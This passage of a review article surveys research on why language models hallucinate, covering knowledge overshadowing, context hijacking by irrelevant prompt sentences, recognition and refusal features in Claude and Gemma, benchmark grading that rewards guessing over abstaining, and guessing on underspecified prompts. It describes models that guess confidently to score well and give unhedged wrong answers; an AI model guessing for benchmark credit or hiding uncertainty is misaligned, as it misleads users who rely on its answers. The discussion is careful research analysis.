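| Phi-2 2.8B | 23.1 | 50.1 | 32.6 | 67.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 16.5 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 60.0 |

The increase with P is consistent, and both P and L act in the direction that the linear memory predicts. But "law" is a strong word for the formula. A logarithm grows without limit, and these rates cannot exceed 100%, which Llama 2 7B reached on random strings at 100:1, up from 78.5% at 10:1. The three lines also do not combine into one formula for changes in several variables at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can count every phrasing of a fact in a real training set, so the law is easier to apply to a planned fine-tuning dataset than to a finished assistant.

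With commercial models, the researchers could change only the prompt. When the prompt said that someone puts a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When the prompt described the contents of the box at greater length but still included the word "dead", GPT-4o answered 50%, the familiar answer to the original thought experiment. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly included Kaplan when asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. Kaplan is known for a different and more famous paper on scaling laws.

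Both studies attribute overshadowing to over-generalisation, where a pattern that holds for the common statements spreads to the rare ones. In the 2024 experiments, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually helps a model generalise, also raised the error rate. The mathematical argument is weaker because it shows only that an upper bound on the model's error on the common statements shrinks as P and L grow, and a model that does better on common statements does not by itself have to do worse on rare ones.

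### Removing a token to see whether it mattered

If a distinguishing token has lost its effect, deleting it should barely change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test. They mask parts of the prompt X one at a time, run the model on each shortened prompt X′, and compute for every plausible next token y

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

A negative value means that the token fits the shortened prompt better than the full one. In the three-fact memory, masking "Messi" gives −0.18 for basketball and +0.82 for football. Basketball ranks first with or without the name, even though the name makes it a worse fit. The test also checks for tokens that become plausible only with the full prompt, since these suggest that the distinguishing words still have some influence. The 2024 version predicted errors with an F1 score of up to 82%.

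The remedy, a decoding method called CoDA, uses this same difference to choose the next token. It considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. Otherwise, it could choose a nonsensical token because its probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million. Xu and colleagues used a similar subtraction to remove default answers, but CoDA first searches for the part of the prompt to leave out, which is not always the subject.

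The table compares the percentage of exactly correct answers from CoDA and from greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. In MemoTrap, the model must write a well-known proverb with an unusual ending. In NQ-Swap, it receives a passage in which a different name replaces the true answer. The last two tests come from the researchers' overshadowing data.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, greedy | Llama 2 7B, CoDA | Mistral 7B, greedy | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
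|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadowing, time | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowing, synthetic | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

Written reasoning helped less. It added 10.7 percentage points for Llama on NQ-Swap and took away one point on the time questions.

These are large gains for a method that needs no training, but the models still failed about half of the synthetic questions and nearly three quarters of NQ-Swap. CoDA also recovers less as P and L increase, where it would be most useful. The tests favor CoDA because the usual answer is wrong in all of them. They therefore don't measure how many right answers the subtraction would make wrong, which happened with Xu and colleagues' version on LAMA. On MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, the requested answer is in the prompt, so the improvement there is in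 following the text rather than recalling a rare fact from the weights.

### True statements that change the answer

The competing association can also come from irrelevant words in the prompt. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but switches to "Chicago" when the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) call this context hijacking in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*. The added sentence is true and a human reader would ignore it, whereas Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J with false statements about Oslo.

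In a larger test, the researchers put "Do not think of" and a false answer in front of CounterFact prompts, up to five times. With more repetitions, the false answer became more probable than the true one in a growing share of prompts in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma. True denials, such as a statement that the tower is not located in Guam, also had this effect. Even a related word could be enough. Mentioning "France" favoured the false answer "French", which shows that the models were not merely copying. Instruction-tuned Gemma was somewhat sensitive to "not", and it took more elaborate sentences to mislead Llama 2 than GPT-2. Sentences containing the true answer improved recall.

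Jiang and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which every token is a string of binary concepts, such as 000 or 011. The prompt contains tokens similar to the answer, and the model has to name the answer. They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task by using attention to average the prompt's tokens and passing the average through a matrix that links each answer to the tokens differing from it in one concept. An answer's score then depends on how many of those tokens the prompt contains.

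A three-concept example shows how extra tokens can divert recall. The prompt 001, 010, 100 contains all three neighbours of 000, so 000 scores 3 and the next-highest score is 2. Adding the token 111 twice leaves 000 at 3 but raises 011, 101 and 110 to 4 each, so the answer is now wrong even though the original three tokens are still in the prompt.

Replacing the learned matrix in small trained transformers with the one from the researchers' proof hardly reduced accuracy, so training seems to find something close to this solution. When only tokens from one cluster were informative, attention learned to favour that cluster, which filters out some of the noise. But the task ignores word order, so a model of this kind could never distinguish "in Chicago" from "not in Chicago". The model shows that association alone is enough to produce hijacking. Jiang and colleagues claim only a partial explanation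 for real language models, some of which can use the word "not".

### Known facts that a model fails to apply

Overshadowing implies that a model can hold a fact and still answer against it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a pair of tests called TrapQA to look for such cases in commercial models. Their theory treats a prompt as activating a key, which is a salient cue, and a task, which is the relation to retrieve for that cue. The probability of an answer y is a sum over all such pairs:

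p(y | prompt) = Σ p(key, task | prompt) · p(y | prompt, key, task)

Suppose one pair leads to the right answer and another, more frequent in training, leads to a wrong one. Hu and colleagues prove that the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one if the prompt does nothing to favour either pair. The result depends largely on that assumption, which leaves frequency as the only difference between the pairs. In a more general version, the prompt can favour the right pair by a limited factor. If that factor is 5 but the wrong pair is 20 times as frequent, the wrong pair still leads by 4 to 1.

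In the main test, a model reads a description and chooses which of two similar scientists it fits. The researchers paired Wikipedia-linked profiles with closely matching attributes, then had Gemini write a description that fits both people except for one decisive fact, which excludes one of them. Two separate questions, called probes, check whether the model knows the decisive fact about each scientist. In a control version, the prompt includes both profiles. The table gives results for 2,925 questions, in per cent.

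| Model | Reasoning | Wrong, names only | Wrong when both probes are right | Share of errors with both probes right | Wrong with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 19.0 | 60.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 34.5 | 55.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6 | 6.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Low | 2.5 | 2.0 | 78.1 | 0.0 |
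| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | High | 3.1 | 2.6 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3 | 6.3 | 53.0 | 0.0 |

In most settings, more than half of the errors concern facts that the model gave correctly when asked separately. The model missed both probes in at most 5.5% of its errors. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures, and the near-perfect scores with profiles show that the model can compare two people. Gemini's low error rate deserves less weight because Gemini helped write the questions.

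It is much less clear whether a more frequent association caused the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Claude with little reasoning, for example, was wrong 17.4% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% otherwise. Facts about a famous person are easier to recall, which probably makes that person easier to rule out. Hu and colleagues conclude that the competition is between specific associations, such as the link between a scientist and an award, and not between names. They could not measure how often those associations occur in the training text, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

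Another possible explanation is that models have difficulty combining facts without writing them down. To choose between two scientists, a model has to recall something about each and compare the results, much like the two-step questions that models often fail when they answer immediately. Claude and DeepSeek improved greatly with reasoning, which fits this explanation at least as well as the theory that a more frequent association displaces the right one.

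The second test presents 500 everyday choices that require no rare facts, but in which a familiar association suggests the wrong action. One asks whether to walk or to tow a trailer to an inspection pad where a tester is waiting to check the trailer's brake battery. Walking is wrong because the tester needs the trailer. DeepSeek without reasoning was wrong on 36.4% of these questions, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. The prompt contains the decisive information, as the sentences about Chicago did, so the errors resemble diverted recall more than failed recall.

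### Tracing an error to the words that trigger it

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a way to find which words displaced the right answer. They work with subsequences, sets of tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence s of the prompt and an output o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [ p(o | the prompt contains s) / p(o) ]

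If a mention of *The Lion King* makes the name Elton John ten times as likely, Ψ is log 10, or about 2.3. OLMo-7B completed a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El" with Elton John, who was not born there. A statement that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made this answer more likely. A faithful completion would have been Elvis Crespo.

If the subsequences act independently, their associations simply add up:

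log p(o | prompt) = log p(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s)

An error occurs when the sum for a wrong answer exceeds the sum for the right one. In overshadowing, a single trigger dominates. When the two sums are close, the outcome depends on random sampling. The independence assumption cannot hold in general, because an output with a probability of 0.1% and four triggers that each make it ten times as likely would have a probability of 1,000%. Sun and colleagues present the formula as an intuition, not a strict account. They also prove that transformers can give different subsequences nearly separate vectors, which would reduce interference, but the proof does not show that training produces such vectors.

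Their tracing method avoids most of these difficulties. It generates many prompts that keep random parts of the original and vary the rest, then measures how often the same wrong output recurs when a given subsequence is present. This is sound causal evidence about the input, because the researchers control which words appear, and a trigger that works in many contexts is unlikely to be an artefact of one sentence. They report that the method identifies triggers better than standard attribution methods and that the triggers match associations in OLMo's training text. The method does not show how the model gets from the prompt to the output.

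*Distributional Semantics Tracing*, by Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), attempts to fill that gap. It combines activation patching, subsequence tracing and other techniques into a network of weighted links between concepts at each layer. Asked about the entrepreneur Elon Ganor, for instance, a model has a strong link from "Elon" and "tech" to "Musk" and a weaker one that uses the full name. The method scores each layer by

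DSS = strength of the correct links / strength of all active links

Bhatia and colleagues identify three layers as this score falls: one where a wrong association first appears, one where it overtakes the right one, and a "commitment layer" after which they consider the error irreversible. In one example with a Qwen 3 model, the financial meaning of a word began to compete with its river-related meaning in the prompt at layer 15, and the error was settled by layer 28. Across their data, the score correlated at −0.863 with the error rate.

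That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers need to know the right answer to decide which links are correct, and they compute the score at the final layer, where the network has nearly chosen its output. Weak correct links at that point are nearly the same thing as a wrong answer. Patching does involve intervention, but showing that an error is irreversible would require strengthening the right association after the commitment layer and finding that the answer no longer changes. The researchers also interpret their results as a fast associative pathway overpowering a slow contextual one, though they concede that they have not causally isolated the two. Their measure of an explanation's faithfulness gives credit for reaching the true answer, which is an odd criterion for explaining why the network gave a false one.

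### Do larger models suffer more or less?

According to Zhang and colleagues, overshadowing gets worse as models get larger. They argue that larger models compress their training data more effectively and merge rare statements into common patterns. This is surprising because, in the theory of associative memories, more parameters mean less interference. Five of the models in their 2024 results on random strings belong to one family, Pythia, and differ mainly in size, so comparing them helps show the effect of size. The figures are again values of R in per cent.

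| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |

The average is flat up to 1.4 billion parameters and then rises by less than 4 percentage points. At 50:1 and 100:1, the largest model did slightly better than the smallest. Phi-2, which has the same number of parameters as the largest Pythia model, averaged 88.7%, so switching model families made more difference than making a Pythia model 17 times larger. The 2025 law also relies on other families for every size above 2.8 billion. Training all the models from scratch removed differences in what they had learned before, but not in their design.

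Larger models mostly do better on tests of ordinary questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which generates questions from a knowledge graph, reports that the rate of failure to recognise the entity in question was 54.75% for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and 11.91% for larger proprietary models. The gap was much smaller for errors of detail, and about 40% of the stronger models' responses contained one false fact. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also finds that larger models still make confident errors based on superficial links, such as guessing a nationality from a surname.

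The two sets of results can both be right because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues hold the imbalance in the training data fixed and measure how often the model gives the more common answer instead of the right one. A test of ordinary questions also includes errors on the many facts that a small model never learned. Larger models make fewer of these errors, so competition between stored associations could cause a larger share of the remaining errors even if it became no more frequent. The evidence that it does become more frequent comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters and depends heavily on comparisons between model families.

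## How a model settles whether to answer at all

Competition between associations influences which answer a model gives, but an assistant can also decline to answer. The Pythia models that Srinivas and colleagues tested represented whether a person was real or invented, yet named a specific place in both cases. Developers train assistants to decline questions they have no answer to, and research on Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemma has identified some of the features involved.

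The same model can guess an answer in one setting and decline to give one in another. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". The model does not recognise the name, but in its training text a sentence like this would almost always continue with a sport, so it guessed one. When a user asked the same question in a conversation, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin.

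### A default that favours declining

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of this apology using the same method as in their Dallas example. Features for sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a second route, through a group of "can't answer" features, outweighed them and produced the apology. Those features are also active where an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond.

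The features that lead the model to decline receive input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, which suggests that the model tends to decline whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. They receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, so the model seems to treat every name as unfamiliar unless other features counteract this.

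For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, other features do. Jordan's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". As an illustration, the model declines when

d − s > a

where d is the strength of the default, s is the suppression from the "known" features and a is the score of the best available answer. For Batkin, s is close to zero and the default wins. For Jordan, s is large.

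The researchers tested this account by changing the model's features. When they activated the "known" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes responded with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although the account suggests that it might. The interventions that did work needed activations far above the features' normal levels. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

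### A familiar name without the fact

The suppression can also occur when the model has no right answer. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous and in Karpathy's field, but he did not write it. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

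Several of the "known" features from the question about Jordan were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer about Karpathy, and activating them made it invent an answer about Batson. The model probably made the error about Karpathy because his name was familiar enough to weaken its default of declining.

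In the inequality above, s depends largely on how familiar the subject is, whereas the right answer depends on both the subject and the relation. A model can recognise Karpathy and associate him with deep learning, yet be unable to recall any paper he wrote. Once the default no longer prevails, the model names the most strongly associated paper, much as a frequent association displaces a rarer one.

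Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the features reflect any deeper awareness of what the model knows. The model may simply make a plausible guess, based on the name, about whether it can answer. The experiment also doesn't show whether the weights lacked Karpathy's papers altogether or stored one that this question failed to retrieve, as happened with many facts in WikiProfile. In either case, recognizing the name would be an unreliable guide to whether the model can answer.

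### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provided earlier evidence for such features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

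They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each entity's name, using sparse autoencoders to separate it into features. For each feature they calculated

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A hypothetical feature active for 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that detect unknown entities. To find general features, the team ranked them by their lowest score across the four entity types and selected the highest-ranked, excluding any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

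The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, and in the 2B model separation peaked at around layer 9. The chosen "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", the invented film *20 Angry Men* and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The "known" feature responded to the real versions. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ends. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

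Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any training as an assistant, but they also affected the chat version. To steer that model, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state x:

x′ = x + αd

Without steering, the 2B chat model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost 100% of the time for all four types of entity, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player about whom it had previously declined to answer.

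Changing the weights did more than steering to make the model answer. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered every matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could write in the "unknown" direction. This suggests that the feature contributes to refusals in normal use. Steering alone is weaker evidence because the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, although the researchers did compare the results with those for ten randomly chosen features at the same strength.

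The features also influence recall. Gemma has attention heads that extract attributes, like those Geva and colleagues found, and these heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to the entity, even when it was famous, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it. Recognition may therefore affect both whether the model answers and how much of the subject's information reaches the final position.

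Despite these features, the model was poor at reporting its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering changed this preference only slightly.

The way the researchers sorted entities makes it hard to separate recognition from knowledge of a particular fact. Entities for which the model gave at least two correct attributes are familiar and well documented, while those for which it gave none are usually neither. A case like Karpathy's, where the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing, could fall into either group or among the discarded entities. The features might track familiarity, the amount of stored information or both.

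A second search came closer to detecting individual errors. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that a chat model had answered, looking for features that differed between right and wrong responses just before the answer. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature had an AUROC of 73.2, meaning it was more active for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the feature responded to undisclosed or undetermined information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature gives some warning of an error but can't reliably identify wrong answers.

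### Replications and the limits of attribution graphs

Ferrando and colleagues repeated their steering experiments on Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The effects went in the same direction as in the 2B model but were weaker. Lindsey and colleagues add evidence from a third developer's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different method, so the general finding that recognition features influence refusal is fairly well supported. The specific default circuit has much less support, because they describe it from a handful of prompts in that one model, released in October 2024.

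An informal replication on the base version of Gemma 2 2B had mixed results. Doubling the strength of the features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top prediction. At five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. Removing the same 4,697 features from the prompt about Jordan lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but so did removing an equal number of random features. Removing 106 features shared by three famous people had little effect.

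These failures are evidence that the model lacks a small, separate set of recognition features, at least one that this method would find. They provide little evidence about a default to decline, which a base model lacks. The success is also ambiguous, because features specific to Jordan probably include some for basketball, and strengthening those would make that word more likely without any general signal that the entity is known.

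Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams, called attribution graphs, describe a replacement network that imitates the model imperfectly. The researchers label the features and group related ones by hand. The replacement also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. That could matter here, since steering recognition features in Gemma changed which tokens attention heads attended to. The graphs also don't normally show why a feature stayed inactive, so the researchers had to compare prompts about Batkin and Jordan to find what suppressed the "can't answer" group.

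*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a more specific problem with this type of replacement network, using a toy model whose true computation was known. The replacement produced the right behaviour but hid how the model computed it, because it rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The usual penalty on the number of active features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

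The apparently direct link from conversation features to "can't answer" features could be a shortcut of this kind. The interventions are more reliable evidence, because the researchers made them in Claude itself and observed its output. They show that the "known" features can allow or prevent an answer, but not that the graph includes every step between the name and the reply.

### Why a base model guesses

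Claude's reply of "Pickleball" is typical of what the first stage of training produces. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation that does not depend on the network's design. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

They compare generating statements with the task of judging whether a statement is valid. The test set for that task contains equal shares of true statements from the training text and random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge, by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. For a base model, the error rates of the two tasks are related by

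generation errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The term δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and their share of the training text.

A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses, V/E, is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of the statements, at least about 19.5% of its responses will be wrong. Training to predict text tends to keep the calibration error δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

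For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's minimum error rate also depends on the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument extends Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how often new items will turn up.

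This limit assumes that every answer is equally likely beforehand and unrelated to the others. Many facts are more predictable, as when a name suggests a nationality. The inequality also applies only to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of questions and answers could avoid all such errors by responding "I don't know" to any other question. An assistant can likewise depart from those statistics and decline more often, so the first stage does not explain why trained assistants still guess.

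### What a wrong answer costs

Kalai and colleagues examine the tests developers use to judge their models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" or asking for clarification, which both score 0.

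The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded answers this way, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scored answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair response containing invented facts. If two models have the same knowledge and only one guesses when uncertain, that model will rank higher on most of these tests.

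Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so abstaining is better. The paper's text gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which does not match its formula. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of about 67%.

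| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 50% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

Exams such as India's JEE have long used similar penalties, and so have earlier tests of language models. The new elements are stating the threshold in the prompt and adopting the rule in widely used benchmarks. When the threshold is stated, developers don't have to guess how cautious a model should be, because a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

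### Objections to the grading account

The result about right-or-wrong grading concerns the best strategy for a test, and it does not show that training makes models follow that strategy. Developers also train for other goals, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which they train the same model under different grading rules and compare how often it guesses.

The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a problem for a strong version of the account, because the model appears to decline by default even though most benchmarks would penalise this. Google similarly reports that it trained Gemma 2 on examples that encourage refusals to reduce invented answers. GPT-5 was released when right-or-wrong grading was still the norm, yet OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, says that the model has significantly fewer hallucinations. Some of that improvement may come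 from greater knowledge or better reasoning. Even so, grading seems to be one pressure among several, and one that developers can partly resist.

Penalties also cannot correct a poor estimate of confidence. If Claude's willingness to answer depends partly on whether it recognises a name, a higher penalty might make it more reluctant to answer questions about anyone. It could then decline the question about Karpathy, but it might also withhold correct answers about people who are only moderately familiar. To avoid this, training would have to make the choice to answer depend more on whether the model knows the particular fact.

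Telling a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This is a single example from May 2025, and the prompt set no penalty for wrong answers, but it shows why we need to test whether models can follow a stated confidence threshold.

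For incomplete prompts, the paper's main limitation, which it acknowledges, is that it defines errors using only the prompt and the response. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones, the mistake depends on something missing from the prompt. The researchers suggest extending the theory to such hidden context but don't do it. They also treat abstention as a single kind of response, although asking a clarifying question could help a user far more than saying "I don't know".

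### A question with no name in it

The question "Of which tribe was this chief?" contains no name, familiar or unfamiliar. The studies of Claude and Gemma compared famous people with obscure or invented ones. They did not test questions that fail to identify the person, so any prediction for this question is an inference from the features they found.

Sadi and colleagues' models answered most such questions, but the simplest prediction is that a model would decline, because the conversation activates its default of declining and no familiar name suppresses it. Either this prediction is wrong for many prompts, or those models work differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

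One possible reason is that familiar topics can suppress the default as names do, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest. The words "tribe" and "chief" belong to a topic on which a model has plenty of information. Another possible reason is that "chief" activates the features for a well-known individual such as Geronimo, which then suppress the default as if the user had named him. The features for unfamiliar names would not prevent this in either case, because the prompt contains no name to activate them.

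Other features might still detect the gap. The "can't answer" group is active when an assistant lacks sufficient information, as it does with this question. Gemma's feature for undisclosed information might also respond to it. Claude's response "Underspecified" is weaker evidence, because the question about Jordan was complete and Claude gave that response after researchers intervened on the model. A direct test would trace the question with and without Geronimo's name and compare how active the "can't answer" features are.

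A model's confidence in a fact can also fail to reflect uncertainty about what the user is referring to. Suppose the word "chief" makes a model recall Geronimo and it is 95% confident of his tribe, but only 30% of users who ask this question mean an Apache chief. With t = 0.75, the expected score based on the model's confidence is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8, so answering seems worthwhile. The actual expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Grading with penalties would discourage this answer only if the model's confidence included the chance that the user meant someone else.

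## How often models guess when a prompt omits information

Researchers can measure how often a model guesses even if they don't know which internal features are responsible. The rate depends heavily on what the prompt leaves out. In one experiment, models asked for the missing information about a third of the time. In another, where the gaps were less obvious, they almost never asked.

### What a prompt can leave out

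"Of which tribe was this chief?" has a missing referent, because nothing in the prompt identifies the chief. Other questions name something but have several possible meanings. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses the example "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?", which could be about a football or baseball team. A missing premise is a fact needed to work out the answer. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A question can also leave the time or place unstated. As *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) points out, "Who was the president?" has different answers for different years.

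Associative recall can fill some of these gaps better than others. A model can retrieve a recent president or the better-known Giants, which may be what the user wanted, but it can't get the weight of a particular dog from associations learned in training.

Even the questions researchers use to test models often omit needed information. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify 3,824 questions from four popular test sets. It labelled 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES as underspecified. These figures are rough, because the classifier was right on only 77% of a sample that one of the researchers checked by hand.

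The answer keys can be doubtful too. For the question in the paper's title, the key lists Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is the second tier of English football and Manchester City plays in the top tier, so the model's answer arguably fits the wording better.

### The same question with and without its referent

Sadi and colleagues ran the most direct test of a missing referent. They took 142 questions from published test sets, 78 on general topics and 64 on specialist ones such as clinical medicine, and wrote a second version of each without its main referent. In May 2026, five open-weight models answered both versions with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The test compares two versions of the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the results.

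The study reports two measures:

coverage = (right answers + wrong answers) / all prompts

selective risk = wrong answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

Selective risk is a model's error rate on the questions it answers rather than declines. A model can lower it by answering only easy questions, so it means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

| Outcome, all five models | Complete prompts | Incomplete prompts |
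|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models had very similar rates of clarification requests, but the missing referent reduced accuracy more in some than in others. Selective risk rose by 18 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B but by only 3 in Nemotron 3 Super.

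| Model | Sought clarification or declined | Selective risk, complete | Selective risk, incomplete | Wrong answers with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

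Across complete and incomplete prompts, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so their wording gave users little warning. Hedged answers were still wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%). But wrong answers to incomplete prompts were hedged only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete prompts (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. The researchers found these by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed some. They also instructed the models to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedges and questions.

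### What "more wrong" means here

When the referent was missing, the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The share that ended in a right answer fell much further, which raised selective risk, the error rate among the answers the models gave. "More wrong" refers to this rate. A user who leaves out the referent is therefore no more likely to get a wrong answer than one who asks the full question, but only about half as likely to get a right one.

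In 469 cases, the same model answered both versions of the same question. Removing the referent turned 97 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of about 16 percentage points. The drop in accuracy is therefore not because the models happened to answer the harder questions.

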